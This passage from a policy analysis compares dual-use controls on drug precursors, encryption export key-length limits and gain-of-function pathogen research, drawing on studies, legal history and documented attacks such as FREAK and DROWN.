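Reuter and Caulkins also objected to judging a control by its initial effect. The benefit depends on how long the effect lasts, and in Cunningham and Liu's data it had almost disappeared after 6 to 24 months. Suppose a rule halves hospital admissions at once and its effect then fades steadily to nothing over 18 months, roughly as in 1995. The total benefit is

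½ × 0.5 × 18 = 4.5 months' worth of admissions.

That sum never grows, while firms and patients bear the cost of the rule for as long as it stays in force.

Some controls appear to have lasted longer. In *Does Regulating Drug Precursors Affect Illicit Drug Markets?*, Giommoni, Stuart Jepsen and Murray (2025) reviewed 26 studies of 37 interventions and judged 14 of the interventions effective, for periods of months to seven years. An American rule on sodium permanganate, introduced in 2006, was among the most durable. Cocaine producers had switched to that chemical after the United States restricted potassium permanganate. After the 2006 rule, the price of cocaine doubled and the number of Americans who had used it in the past year fell by 32 percent. Neither the supply nor the number of users had recovered much when the data ended, five to eight years later.

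In his earlier review, Giommoni doubted that the rule alone caused the decline. Cocaine takes 18 to 24 months to get from the coca harvest to an American street, yet the market seemed to react at once. Colombia had also changed its strategy in 2006, and its cocaine seizures rose by 60 percent over the next three years. If Colombian police caused much of the decline, the best example of a lasting chemical control is considerably weaker.

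### Cold medicines

Between 2004 and 2006, 35 American states passed their own limits on cold medicines. They did so at different times, so Dobkin, Nicosia and Weinberg could compare states that had a law with states that did not have one yet. For each state and month they estimated

outcome = (β × law) + state effect + month effect + error,

where *law* is 0 before the limits and 1 afterwards, and β is the change that the limits caused. Their main estimates also allowed for a separate trend in each state.

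The police discovered about five fewer laboratories a month in a typical state, a fall of 36 percent. The true fall may have been larger, since pharmacy logbooks helped some officers find the laboratories that remained. But the price of methamphetamine didn't rise, and its purity didn't fall. The share of workers who tested positive for amphetamines stayed the same, and the estimate was precise enough to rule out a change of more than about a tenth.

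People apparently bought methamphetamine from somewhere else. The DEA estimated that smaller American laboratories made only about 35 percent of the methamphetamine consumed in the country in 2004, and that more than half probably came from Mexico. A later study by Freylejer and Orr, summarised by Giommoni and colleagues, did find higher prices after the state laws, by 30 to 35 percent near the Mexican border and 40 to 55 percent far from it. Freylejer and Orr calculated that extra imports had cancelled 62 to 83 percent of the effect on price. On those figures, a 35 percent rise would have been about 90 to 200 percent without the extra imports. The two studies disagree about prices, but both attribute the laws' limited effect to imports.

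Producers inside the United States also learned to evade the limits by "smurfing", where each member of a group buys a legal amount. Oregon in 2006 and Mississippi in 2010 responded by requiring a prescription. *Are Prescription-only Precursor Control Laws a Prescription to Lower the Social Costs* (Scott Cunningham, Finlay and Stoecker, 2014) compared Mississippi with a weighted average of other states that had followed the same trend. Over two years, police found 1,209 small laboratories in Mississippi, 65 percent fewer than the 3,500 predicted by the comparison. The study found no effect on the drug's price.

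Fewer home laboratories mean fewer fires and less toxic waste for the neighbours, but this gain is small compared with the harm from the drug. Cunningham, Finlay and Stoecker cite national estimates for 2005 of $29 million for cleaning up laboratories and $32 million for injuries and deaths in them. Together these are about 0.3 percent of the $23 billion that methamphetamine cost the country that year.

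The evidence from Oregon is more favourable. Medical Xpress (2010) reports that doctors there associated the prescription rule with fewer medical problems from methamphetamine. But the rule took effect between the two stages of the federal retail law and less than a year after Mexico started cutting its pseudoephedrine imports, so it is hard to tell how much the rule itself contributed.

Controls on pseudoephedrine burden cold sufferers, though the burden is hard to measure. Where the drug requires a prescription, people have to pay for a doctor's appointment to treat a blocked nose. Even the milder retail limits changed what people bought, because manufacturers replaced pseudoephedrine in many products with phenylephrine, which shops could keep on open shelves. For more than 15 years, many people avoided the queue at the counter by buying phenylephrine. In 2023, advisers to the US drug regulator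 concluded unanimously that it does not relieve congestion when swallowed.

### Mexico and a different starting chemical

In November 2005, Mexico began limiting pseudoephedrine imports to the amount it needed for medical use. The authorities then closed a pharmaceutical company whose head, Zhenli Ye Gon, they suspected of importing pseudoephedrine illegally, and they seized more than $200 million in cash. In 2008, Mexico banned pseudoephedrine and ephedrine, except for a few uses such as research.

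The closure seems to have mattered more than the ban. Admissions for methamphetamine treatment fell by 56 percent in Mexico and 48 percent in Texas after the closure. After the ban, they fell by 15 percent in Mexico and did not change in Texas. This comparison may somewhat understate the ban's effect, because the market was already short of pseudoephedrine when the ban began. In 2010 the US Department of Justice linked a fall in American methamphetamine supplies in 2007 and early 2008 to Mexico's restrictions.

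Mexican producers then moved to phenyl-2-propanone, another chemical in Table I. In *Mexico's precursor chemical controls*, Cunningham, Maxwell and colleagues tracked the change through the composition of drug samples in the United States, where less potent types of methamphetamine became more common. The weaker drug may have reduced harm for a while, even where the number of users stayed the same. But producers improved their methods, and by the late 2010s American laboratories were again finding that most of the methamphetamine they tested was pure and potent.

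Mexicans had lost access to a common cold remedy, while methamphetamine makers now got their ingredients from further away. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission (2016) estimated that Mexican organisations made about 90 percent of the methamphetamine Americans used and got about 80 percent of their precursors from China.

### Fentanyl and the unlisted relatives

Fentanyl is even harder to control through a list. It is so potent that producers need only small amounts of any ingredient, and chemists can make it from many different starting chemicals. The UN's drug commission listed two fentanyl precursors in 2017, three more in 2022 and another two in 2024. Each time, suppliers began to offer closely related chemicals that were still legal to ship. Officials call some of these "designer precursors", which are altered just enough to fall outside the list and which a buyer can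 easily turn back into a listed chemical.

Governments can respond by listing a whole chemical family at once. The 2024 vote partly did this. Besides the two fentanyl precursors, it covered 16 precursors of amphetamine-type drugs (INCB, 2025), many of them nearly identical. American regulators write some entries so that listing a fentanyl precursor also covers several classes of its derivatives. A trafficker then has to find a different family, which takes more chemistry than altering one molecule. But a family can include compounds that have legitimate uses or that nobody has made yet, and a drug company that wants to test one has to work out whether it needs a licence.

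Another response is to put chemicals with no known legitimate use on a watch list. A large order for one of them is suspicious, and banning them costs industry almost nothing. The European Union has proposed a similar regulation, which would replace its two existing laws on precursors and create a separate category for designer precursors, with its own duties for companies. UNODC, the UN drugs office, reports that the UN commission called for better early warning of these chemicals at its 2026 session. Governments can already use a version of INCB's online system to voluntarily warn one another about shipments of unlisted chemicals.

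| Reply | Cost to industry | Way around it |
|---|---|---|
| List one chemical | Licences and records for its users | An unlisted relative |
| List a family | The same for every member, plus doubt about new compounds | A different family |
| Restrict chemicals with no legitimate use | Very little, apart from research | A chemical that does have a use |
| Voluntary notices | Some paperwork and delay | Exporters and countries that don't take part |

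Precursor law comes closest to cleanly separating harmful from beneficial uses in the third row of the table. But that approach pushes traffickers towards ordinary industrial chemicals, where any restriction affects many honest firms. A rule against supplying any chemical for drug-making would avoid the need for a list, as the general purpose criterion does for weapons. Prosecutors would then have to prove what the seller knew, which is difficult with a broker who asks no questions.

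### Did a precursor shortage reduce overdose deaths?

American deaths from synthetic opioids, mostly fentanyl, rose more than 25-fold in 15 years and reached 76,000 in 2023. They began to fall in the middle of that year, and by the end of 2024 the annual rate was down by more than a third. Vangelov, Reuter and colleagues (2026), in *Did the illicit fentanyl trade experience a supply shock?*, argue that a fentanyl shortage was a large part of the reason. The drug's purity declined, police seized less of it, and Reddit users complained much more often that they couldn't find any. Deaths fell in Canada at about the same time, which points to a cause outside American health policy. Vangelov and colleagues suggest that China may have acted against companies that sell the chemicals used to make fentanyl.

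The link to China is the least certain part. China controlled three fentanyl precursors in September 2024 and two more in July 2025, and that November it began requiring licences to export 13 chemicals to North America. All these steps came more than a year after deaths had begun to fall. If China caused the shortage, it must have done so through earlier, less visible enforcement.

The Cato Institute, which opposes drug prohibition, accepts that a shortage may have contributed but expects it to be temporary, because producers can buy precursors from India or Myanmar or switch to nitazenes, synthetic opioids made from different chemicals. It also reports a reply by the epidemiologists Donald Burke and Hawre Jalal. They think deaths surged above a long-running trend during the pandemic and that this surge would have subsided anyway, and they suggest that many of the people at greatest risk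 had already died.

That explanation fits the number of deaths, and it could also fit Canada, which had its own pandemic. It fits the fall in purity less well. A smaller population of users would buy less fentanyl, but dealers would have no obvious reason to dilute it. The fall in purity makes some kind of shortage likely, but it doesn't show whether producers ran short of precursors or had some other problem.

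The National Security Data and Policy Institute's *Precursors, Ports, and Pills* (2026) finds that observed shipments of precursors fell noticeably as Mexico tightened its rules and port inspections. It also warns that traffickers can mislabel cargo, change routes and bribe officials, so the decline could reflect less trade or better concealment.

### Few suppliers and slow substitutes

The clearest successes against methamphetamine came in the United States in 1995 and in Mexico in 2007, each time when the authorities removed a supplier that much of the market depended on. Dobkin and Nicosia, quoted in Shostack's *It's hard to change a market*, credited the American success to a "highly concentrated input supply market" and doubted that anyone could repeat it with cocaine or heroin. Ephedrine and pseudoephedrine come from large, complex factories, so few firms make them, and a trafficker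 who loses a big supplier can't simply set up another. Retail limits, by contrast, affected tens of thousands of pharmacies and mostly eliminated laboratories that the market could do without.

The other condition is how long producers need to adapt. When a rule covered powder but not tablets, they only had to buy a different product. Moving production to Mexico required larger organisations and smuggling routes, many of which already existed. Switching to phenyl-2-propanone took longest, because producers needed years to make a drug from it that was as potent as the old one. Fentanyl producers may be able to buy a related chemical that is not yet listed from the same supplier.

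Closing a corrupt supplier also does the least damage to legitimate users. The closures of 1995 and 2007 punished particular companies for what they had done, and people with colds could still buy the same tablets. But investigators have to find such a company first, and about a year later they have to find the one that replaced it.

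## Why did key-length limits on encryption exports fail?

Controls on drug ingredients worked best when a few large factories made the ingredient. Encryption software needs no factory, because anyone with a copy can make another for free. The US government still spent most of the 1990s trying to slow the spread of strong encryption abroad, using key length as a proxy for strength. Companies could easily export software with short keys, which many people assumed American intelligence agencies could break, but they needed a licence for most products with longer keys. The limit was easier to state and check than almost any other, but by January 2000 officials had dropped it for nearly all commercial products.

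### Keys and brute-force search

With a symmetric cipher, the sender and recipient use the same secret key, a string of 0s and 1s called bits, to scramble and unscramble a message. If the cipher has no mathematical weakness, an eavesdropper has to try one key after another until a readable message appears. Cryptographers call this a brute-force search.

A key of *n* bits has 2ⁿ possible values, so a 40-bit key has

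2⁴⁰ = 1,099,511,627,776, or about 1.1 trillion.

A computer that tries a million keys a second needs 12.7 days to try every 40-bit key. On average, it finds the right one after a little over six days. A 56-bit key has 16 more bits, which multiplies the work by 2¹⁶ = 65,536, so the same computer would need about 2,280 years to try every key.

An eavesdropper can divide the work of trying every key among any number of machines, so the time it takes depends on how much the eavesdropper can spend. Blaze, Diffie and colleagues (1996) point out in *Minimal Key Lengths for Symmetric Ciphers to Provide Adequate Commercial Security* that encrypting with a 128-bit key typically takes little more computing than with a 40-bit one. A limit on key length therefore saved users almost no computing and made eavesdropping far cheaper.

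### From munition to ordinary export

American law treated encryption as a munition from 1954, and until 1983 every export needed its own licence. This troubled few people while the main users were soldiers, diplomats and spies. Then banks began to need encryption to wire money, and in 1977 the government adopted a public cipher with a 56-bit key, the Data Encryption Standard (DES), to protect its own unclassified data.

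In 1992 the government agreed with a software trade group to make it easier to export mass-market programs with 40-bit keys. A National Research Council committee could find no analytical basis for the 40-bit figure and reported in *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) that the number was most likely a political compromise.

In November 1996 President Clinton moved commercial encryption from the State Department's munitions list to the Commerce Department's list of dual-use goods. A rule in the Federal Register (1996) then allowed companies to export products with 56-bit keys, 16 bits longer than the previous limit, for two years if they promised to work on "key recovery". This was in effect a back door that let officials with legal authority decrypt a user's data without the user's help. Each company had to submit a business plan, and the Commerce Department renewed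 its permission every six months only if the company was meeting the plan's milestones.

In 1998 the US government eased the rules for 56-bit products generally and backed away from key recovery, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls*. That December the 33 members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, which coordinates export controls, agreed to exempt mass-market products with keys of up to 64 bits from controls. This was a new restriction for some members, which had previously exempted all mass-market software.

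In September 1999 the United States announced that it would let companies export encryption of any key length to most buyers after a technical review, except to countries it accused of supporting terrorism. The new rules took effect in January 2000, and the Wassenaar members dropped their 64-bit limit for mass-market products at the end of that year.

### How quickly people broke the permitted keys

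| Date | Key | Equipment | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 1995 | 40 bits | About 120 workstations and a few parallel computers | 8 days |
| January 1996 | 40 bits | One graphics computer costing $83,000 | 8 days |
| June 1997 | 56 bits | Thousands of volunteers' computers | 96 days |
| Early 1998 | 56 bits | Tens of thousands of computers | 39 days |
| July 1998 | 56 bits | One purpose-built machine costing under $250,000 | 56 hours |
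| January 1999 | 56 bits | The same machine and nearly 100,000 PCs | 22 hours 15 minutes |

In the first of these breaks, Damien Doligez of the French research institute INRIA decrypted an order form with a made-up name and address that someone had sent to the browser company Netscape in "secure" mode. A student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology then did the same with a single computer.

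The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a civil liberties group, built the 1998 machine to refute officials who said that breaking one DES message would take multimillion-dollar computer networks months. An ordinary PC controlled a large array of custom chips, which together tried 88 billion keys a second. In 56 hours they tried

88 billion × 201,600 seconds = 1.8 × 10¹⁶ keys,

or about a quarter of all 56-bit keys. The EFF was somewhat lucky, since an average search would have taken 4.7 days. A machine of that speed could go through every 40-bit key in under 13 seconds. The decrypted message read "It's time for those 128-, 192-, and 256-bit keys".

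Cryptographers had expected this. In January 1996 Blaze and colleagues calculated that a hobbyist with a $400 plug-in card could find a 40-bit key in about five hours, for eight cents. They estimated that a company spending $300,000 on custom chips could find a DES key in three hours. They recommended keys of at least 75 bits for immediate use and 90 bits for data that must stay secret for 20 years.

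"Minimal Key Lengths for Symmetric Ciphers to Provide Adequate Commercial Security", published in early 1996, overestimated how quickly DES could be broken. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a non-profit group, broke DES in 1998 with a machine that cost nearly as much as the paper had assumed but was almost 40 times slower than predicted. The National Research Council made a larger error in the other direction. Later in 1996, its committee recommended that companies be free to export DES. It thought DES would be good enough for most purposes for another decade because only very well-funded organisations could break it.

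Experts disagreed about 56-bit keys, but the evidence against 40-bit keys was already overwhelming. The government still made 40 bits the limit for companies that would not commit to key recovery.

### Why the limit failed

An official cannot tell from a key's length whether its user is a hospital or a smuggler, since both want messages that nobody else can read. Blaze and colleagues advised designers to use the same strong encryption for everything, because sorting messages by importance takes more effort than encrypting them all well. Most legitimate demand was therefore for keys longer than the export limits allowed.

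Officials partly recognised that key length was a poor way to separate harmful from beneficial uses, and they made exceptions for particular purposes and users. Companies could export encryption products of any strength if the products were solely for banking, and the foreign subsidiaries of American firms could usually get licences for strong encryption. These exceptions separated uses better than key length did, because a program that only transfers money is of little use to someone plotting a crime by email. They were adequate while banks were the main customers, but ordinary companies needed the same protection once people began to shop and sign contracts online.

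The National Research Council describes a multinational company that had trouble getting permission for strong encryption at its support office in China because a Chinese firm owned the office. Intruders broke in and apparently copied paper documents and computer files, and encryption would have limited the damage.

The rules also weakened encryption inside the United States, where no law restricted it. American technology companies made about half their sales abroad, and many didn't want to support two versions of a product. Netscape sold a boxed version of its browser with 128-bit keys, but it limited the downloadable version, which most Americans used, to 40 bits because foreigners could get it too. The distributors of Kerberos, a program that checks users' identities, removed its encryption code to avoid trouble, although the government hadn't meant to restrict such programs.

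The limit gave less protection each year as computers got faster. If the computing power available for a given price doubles every 18 months, a key of fixed length loses one bit of strength in that time. The government would have had to raise the limit to about 45 bits by 2000 just to preserve the protection that 40 bits gave in 1992. Faster computers don't fully explain the failure, though, because the limit was too low for commerce from the start. By the same rule of thumb, finding a 40-bit key would have cost only about 40 cents in 1992, compared with eight cents in late 1995. Cheaper computing made the weakness easier to demonstrate.

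Buyers could get strong encryption from foreign or free software instead. In 1991 the American programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a free program with strong encryption that soon spread abroad over the internet. Prosecutors investigated him for three years and then dropped the case. By March 1996 a security company, Trusted Information Systems, had counted 1,181 encryption products worldwide. Customs officers could not tell a disk of encryption software from any other disk. A company could also legally sell a program without encryption to a foreign partner, who then added the encryption.

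Under the usual rules for dual-use goods, officials had to consider whether foreign buyers could get something equivalent elsewhere. *Administration of Export Controls on Encryption Products* (Clinton, 1996) set that requirement aside when it moved control of encryption exports to the Commerce Department. President Clinton argued that exports could do harm even where foreign products were comparable, and that debating the facts publicly would reveal secrets. This let the government keep controls that might well have failed that review.

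The count of 1,181 products exaggerates the choice buyers had. The National Research Council's committee read the brochures and manuals of some foreign products and found serious flaws. One British program, for example, accepted a one-letter password. American products were not necessarily safer, but most people wanted encryption inside the word processors and browsers they already used, and a government study had found no foreign general-purpose software that offered it. Most other users therefore took what American companies supplied, although determined users could easily find a substitute.

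The controls were also challenged in court as a violation of free speech. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program he had written, and the State Department told him he needed a licence. He sued in 1995, and the next year a federal judge ruled that source code, the form in which programmers write software, is speech. In his order, Clinton responded that the government controlled encryption software for its "functional capacity" and not for any information it conveyed. In May 1999 an appeals court panel ruled for Bernstein by two votes to one. The court then agreed to rehear the case, which set that decision aside, and the government relaxed its rules before the rehearing. The case put pressure on the government but did not produce a final ruling against it.

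Printed code was already exempt from the export rules, but putting the same text on the internet might have been a crime, so the EFF published the design of its DES-cracking machine only as a paper book. COSIC, a research group at a Belgian university, then scanned the printed code back into a computer, according to its *EFF DES Cracker Source Code*.

The growth of online commerce was probably the most important of these causes. PGP had been available since 1991 and the weakness of 40-bit keys was publicly known by 1995, yet the government kept limiting key length for several more years. During those years, online commerce gave a much larger part of American industry a reason to oppose the limit.

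### Did the controls buy time?

Defenders of the controls expected only to delay the spread of strong encryption. Senior intelligence officials told the National Research Council's committee that they would gradually lose the ability to read foreign messages and wanted to postpone that loss. Much of the traffic they intercepted was still unencrypted. The United States supplied over half of the information technology sold worldwide, so weakening American products affected users almost everywhere. The committee agreed that the controls had significantly slowed the use of encryption.

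It is harder to tell how much the export controls slowed the use of encryption abroad. Americans offer a rough comparison because they could legally use any encryption they liked. Few people encrypted their messages in the United States or abroad. If the controls had been the main reason foreigners did not, Americans should have encrypted far more of their messages than foreigners did. The comparison is imperfect because many Americans were using products weakened for export. The committee blamed the low use of encryption on both the controls and a general lack of concern about security.

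The years after 2000 are better evidence because the limits had gone. Even so, it took until about the end of 2016 for half of the pages loaded in the Firefox browser to be encrypted. Cost, inconvenience and indifference were evidently enough to delay encryption for many years without export limits.

The controls were also least effective against the most important targets. Major powers designed their own ciphers, and a careful criminal could download PGP. People who used whatever encryption came with their software were much easier to intercept. Some of them must have been worth intercepting, though outsiders cannot judge what the agencies learned. The controls probably kept careless targets readable for a few more years, but the weak keys also exposed millions of ordinary users of the same software to anyone with a $400 card.

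### The weak modes that stayed behind

Some of the damage came long after the rules had changed. When a browser connects to a secure website, the browser and server first agree on a cipher that both support. To comply with the export rules, designers included deliberately weak "export" modes. Adrian (2016) notes in *A Retrospective on the Use of Export Cryptography* that the 1999 standard for TLS, the web's main security protocol, still included these modes. Many servers kept supporting them long after the limits had ended.

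The export rules had also limited public-key encryption, which lets two computers that have never communicated agree on a secret key. Known mathematical shortcuts make public keys easier to break than symmetric keys of the same length, so public keys have to be much longer. The export limit was 512 bits, which is weak for a public key.

In 2015 and 2016 researchers announced three attacks that exploited these leftovers:

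- In FREAK, an attacker who can intercept a connection tricks the server into using a 512-bit key of the RSA type, and a bug in the browser lets it accept the weak key. The attacker could break such a key for around $100, according to Threatpost.
- Logjam does much the same to another public-key method, Diffie-Hellman. Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues (2015), in *Imperfect Forward Secrecy*, traced it to a flaw in TLS itself, which meant that it affected every modern browser.
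- DROWN works against servers that still support SSLv2, a protocol from 1995. An attacker records modern connections and then uses the old protocol's 40-bit export mode to extract the secret of one of them. The general form of the attack took less than eight hours of rented computing, cost about $440 and decrypted roughly one in 900 recorded connections.

Durumeric, Adrian and colleagues (2015) scanned the internet to count the servers vulnerable to FREAK, and other researchers did the same for Logjam and DROWN.

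| Attack | Announced | Sites with certificates that browsers trust | Million most popular domains |
|---|---|---|---|
| FREAK | March 2015 | 36.7 percent | 9.6 percent |
| Logjam | May 2015 | 3.4 percent | 8.4 percent |
| DROWN | March 2016 | 22 percent | 25 percent |

Of all secure web servers, whether or not browsers trusted them, 26.3 percent were vulnerable to FREAK and 33 percent to DROWN. Logjam affected 14.8 percent of the mail servers that offered encryption.

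These are shares of servers that someone could have attacked, and the researchers who discovered DROWN had no reason to believe that anyone had used it. Administrators also responded quickly to FREAK, soon reducing the share of vulnerable servers from 36.7 percent to 6.5 percent. The export rules were not the only cause, since FREAK depended on browser bugs and experts had long known that SSLv2 was insecure for other reasons. Even so, 16 years after the government stopped requiring a 40-bit mode, a third of secure web servers were open to an attack that used one.

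### What remains of the limits

American export law still uses two of the old key-length thresholds. Products that encrypt data with symmetric keys longer than 56 bits are generally on the Commerce Department's control list, and mass-market products are subject to extra procedures above 64 bits. Almost every modern product exceeds both thresholds. The American government's guidance, reproduced in *Cryptographic Key Length Recommendation*, lists 128-bit keys for use through 2030 and beyond.

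A company whose product exceeds the limits can now sell it in most of the world after classifying it and, in some cases, asking the Commerce Department to review it. The restrictions that still block sales depend on the buyer, as with some foreign governments, or on the destination, as with Iran and North Korea.

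## Why is dangerous pathogen research hard to fence off?

The results of biology experiments are as easy to copy as encryption software. A paper might show which mutations would let a bird virus spread between people. Surveillance laboratories could then watch for those mutations in wild viruses and vaccine developers could prepare, but someone who wants to start a pandemic could read the paper too.

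Unlike encryption, the experiment also carries the risk that the altered virus could escape. Gain-of-function research gives an organism a new or stronger trait. Most of it is harmless, and the dispute concerns the small part that could make a pathogen spread more easily or cause worse disease. Even if a laboratory keeps the virus locked up, it can't control who uses the results once they are published. *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024) compares four technologies, including encryption and genetic engineering, and concludes that nonphysical assets are far harder to govern than physical ones.

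Experts also disagree about how much society would lose by stopping such work. Auditors working for the US Congress interviewed eight specialists for GAO's *High Risk Research* (2026). Seven said the research had advanced knowledge of pathogens, but the eight split evenly on whether it had helped to produce vaccines or treatments. The literature the auditors reviewed identified no outbreak that the research had definitely caused, although one article raised a laboratory accident as a possible origin of Covid-19.

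### Agents, experiments and expected outcomes

The oldest American rule for separating out dangerous pathogen research is based on a list of microbes and toxins called "select agents". Congress ordered controls on shipping them in 1996, after a man bought plague bacteria by mail without a legitimate reason. It extended the controls to possession after the anthrax letters of 2001. Anyone who holds one of the roughly 60 listed agents must register, pass a government background check and admit inspectors. The rule is fairly easy to enforce because it depends on whether a laboratory has a listed agent.

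The list burdens safe and risky work alike. Beatrice Dias and colleagues found in 2010 that American research on anthrax and Ebola kept growing under the rules, but each published paper cost about two to five times as much. The list also misses dangerous work on unlisted microbes. In 2001 Australian scientists who were trying to make mice infertile reported that they had accidentally created a mousepox virus that killed even vaccinated mice. Mousepox doesn't infect people, but the result raised fears that someone could alter smallpox in a similar way.

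A committee of the National Research Council, chaired by the geneticist Gerald Fink, proposed a different line in *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism* (2004). It named seven classes of experiment that deserved review before they began, whatever the microbe. These were experiments that would

- make a vaccine ineffective,
- make a pathogen resistant to useful drugs,
- make a microbe more virulent,
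- make it spread more easily,
- change which species it infects,
- help it evade detection, or
- help someone turn it into a weapon.

These classes cover the kind of change that made mousepox dangerous, but a review might have missed the mousepox experiment because the scientists didn't expect the result. The classes also include a lot of ordinary medical research, such as studies of how bacteria become resistant to antibiotics. This breadth was tolerable because the Fink committee wanted the classes to prompt discussion and expected most of the work to go ahead.

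Another approach is to ask how dangerous the product of an experiment would probably be. The US health department adopted this test in 2017 for research "reasonably anticipated to create, transfer, or use enhanced potential pandemic pathogens", as quoted by MeriTalk. This test comes closest to the harm itself, but nobody can measure a product's danger in advance.

| Line | What a reviewer checks | Over-restriction | Leakage |
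|---|---|---|---|
| List of agents | Which microbe the laboratory holds | Safe work on listed agents | Dangerous work on unlisted ones |
| List of experiments | What the researcher plans to do | Routine work, such as studies of drug resistance | Results that nobody planned |
| Expected outcome | How dangerous the product is likely to be | Work that a reviewer overrates | Work that a reviewer underrates |

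Estimates of the risk from dangerous pathogen research can differ enormously. In 2014 the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch and the biosecurity specialist Thomas Inglesby estimated that one laboratory working for a year on highly transmissible, virulent flu had between a 1 in 10,000 and a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a pandemic. Ron Fouchier, a Dutch virologist who did such work, put the risk from his own laboratory at less than once in 33 billion years. These estimates differ by a factor of more than three million, so a rule based on expected harm could ban or allow the work depending on which one the reviewer believes.

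### The H5N1 papers

In late 2011, Fouchier's group in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's in Wisconsin were preparing to publish in *Science* and *Nature*. Each group had made a form of the bird flu virus H5N1 that could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. H5N1 had killed about 60 percent of the people known to have caught it, but it hardly ever passed from one person to another.

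The US government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel set up after the Fink report, to examine the papers. In December 2011 the board recommended that the journals publish the conclusions without the details that would let someone repeat the work. Its members feared that a wrong decision either way would do harm, but that publication could never be undone. In January 2012, 39 flu researchers announced a voluntary pause in this kind of research to allow time for debate. They planned to stop for 60 days, but the pause lasted a year.

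The researchers argued that laboratories needed the details of the H5N1 experiments to recognise dangerous changes in wild viruses. Many scientists had doubted that H5N1 could spread between mammals at all, and the experiments gave governments a reason to take the threat more seriously. Critics replied that surveillance was too patchy and slow for the information to help much, and that wild viruses might become able to spread between mammals through different changes.

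A meeting at the World Health Organization in February, attended mostly by flu specialists, favoured full publication. At the end of March the advisory board looked at revised versions of both papers and reversed itself, unanimously for Kawaoka's and by 12 votes to 6 for Fouchier's. The revised papers made clearer that the ferrets infected through the air had not died, and the board heard new evidence that the mutations could be useful in surveillance. The board also had no workable way to give the details only to those who needed them. Health officials in many countries would have needed them, and American export and freedom-of-information laws made it hard to set up a restricted list of readers.

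The board had tried to separate beneficial readers from harmful ones, but found that no system existed for doing so. The Dutch government separately required Fouchier to get an export licence before he sent his paper to an American journal. He objected, but applied and received the licence. Both papers had appeared in full by June 2012.

The US government responded to the dispute with a narrower rule that combined two lists. Officials would review federally funded research only if it involved one of 15 agents, including H5N1, and could produce one of seven outcomes, most of them similar to Fink's. Some advocates of tougher oversight were unhappy with the rule, according to *New U.S. Rules Increase Oversight of H5N1 Studies, Other Risky Science* (Malakoff and Enserink, 2013). But combining the lists kept the burden small. The Washington Examiner's *US issues new rules for university germ research*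 reports that officials checked a few hundred projects on the 15 agents and found only a handful that needed special attention.

### From the funding pause to the 2024 policy

In 2014, workers at American government laboratories mishandled live anthrax, shipped a flu sample contaminated with H5N1, and found forgotten vials of smallpox in a storeroom. That October the government stopped funding experiments expected to make flu or the coronaviruses that cause SARS and MERS more dangerous in mammals. The pause stopped 21 projects, but officials later exempted 10 of them, judging that the work should continue. Five of those 10 concerned MERS, for which researchers needed a suitable laboratory animal to test treatments.

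The 2017 test that replaced the pause may have erred in the other direction, by catching too few projects. GAO reports that by July 2025 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, had sent four projects for the department's special review. Researchers changed three of them to make them acceptable, and the department did not fund the fourth. Over much of the same period, NIH supported 200 to 300 proposals and projects a year involving the agents on the older list. The four referrals might mean that very little research was dangerous enough to need the review, or that officials read the test narrowly.

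There is some evidence for the narrow reading. NIH had funded work on bat coronaviruses in Wuhan through an American organisation, EcoHealth Alliance, and had decided the test didn't apply because nobody had shown that those viruses infected people. In 2021 NIH disclosed that one of the altered viruses had unexpectedly made mice sicker than the original did. NIH said EcoHealth had failed to report this promptly, but EcoHealth disputed that. NIH also said these viruses were too distantly related to the Covid-19 virus to have been its source. The episode shows a gap in the review, whatever the origin of the pandemic.

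The word "enhanced" was also hard to apply because it needs a baseline. In 2022 Boston University researchers combined parts of two Covid strains, and the hybrid killed 80 percent of the mice infected with it. Critics called it enhanced because the milder parent strain had killed none. The university said the hybrid was less dangerous than the other parent, which had killed all the mice.

The advisory board proposed extending review to pathogens with low fatality rates, since Covid had killed a small share of those infected and still devastated the world (Zimmer and Mueller, 2022). In May 2024 the White House announced a policy that adopted much of this proposal and combined the separate reviews. Lipsitch, who had long called for tighter rules, gave it an A minus and said it was clearer than the old guidance (Zimmer and Mueller, 2024). Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University, who worried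 more about impeding useful work, was also fairly positive, though she thought the policy's success would depend on how officials interpreted it.

Nobody found out whether they were right, because President Trump ordered the policy replaced on 5 May 2025. It had been due to take effect the next day, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*.

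### The ban on "dangerous" research

Trump's order, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (White House, 2025), directed agencies to suspend funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research". It defined this as work that could significantly affect society and that sought or achieved any of seven outcomes. The outcomes closely follow those in the 2012 rule, but the order left out that rule's list of 15 agents.

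That omission greatly affected research on tuberculosis, which was not among the 15. By July 2025 NIH had suspended more than 40 projects. Treatment Action Group (2025), which campaigns for tuberculosis research, counted at least 22 on tuberculosis. Officials had flagged 12 of these under the outcome about drug resistance, although most of the suspended studies used common techniques to study how the bacterium survives treatment. Tuberculosis is unlikely to cause a new pandemic, because it spreads slowly and antibiotics can usually cure it, but it kills more than a million people a year, which makes research on it important.

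The campaigners have a stake in this, but their count fits a later report in *Science*. Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese translation of that report, says that 40 projects were still on hold and that about half concerned tuberculosis. Some of the others studied the antibodies that people make against pathogens, without using the pathogens directly.

NIH explained the suspensions in a statement that OncoDaily reposted as *The Full List of Potential dGOF Projects was Ordered for Pause*. Its infectious-disease institute had listed every project that might fit the definition, then removed those it considered safe. NIH's principal deputy director, Matthew Memoli, told the staff to submit the full list because the order reserved the final decision for a later policy. The suspensions therefore show which projects the seven outcomes cover when nobody exercises judgement, not that NIH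 found each project dangerous. A temporary hold of this kind becomes hard to defend after more than a year.

The promised *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) arrived in July, almost a year late. It describes itself as a shift from lists to risk. It bars federal money for research that seeks, achieves or has a "substantial risk" of achieving one of the seven outcomes and could seriously harm society. If such a result is only possible, a new independent board must review the project and advise the funding agency, normally within 90 days. The policy doesn't prohibit developing essential medical products, and it allows faster reviews in emergencies.

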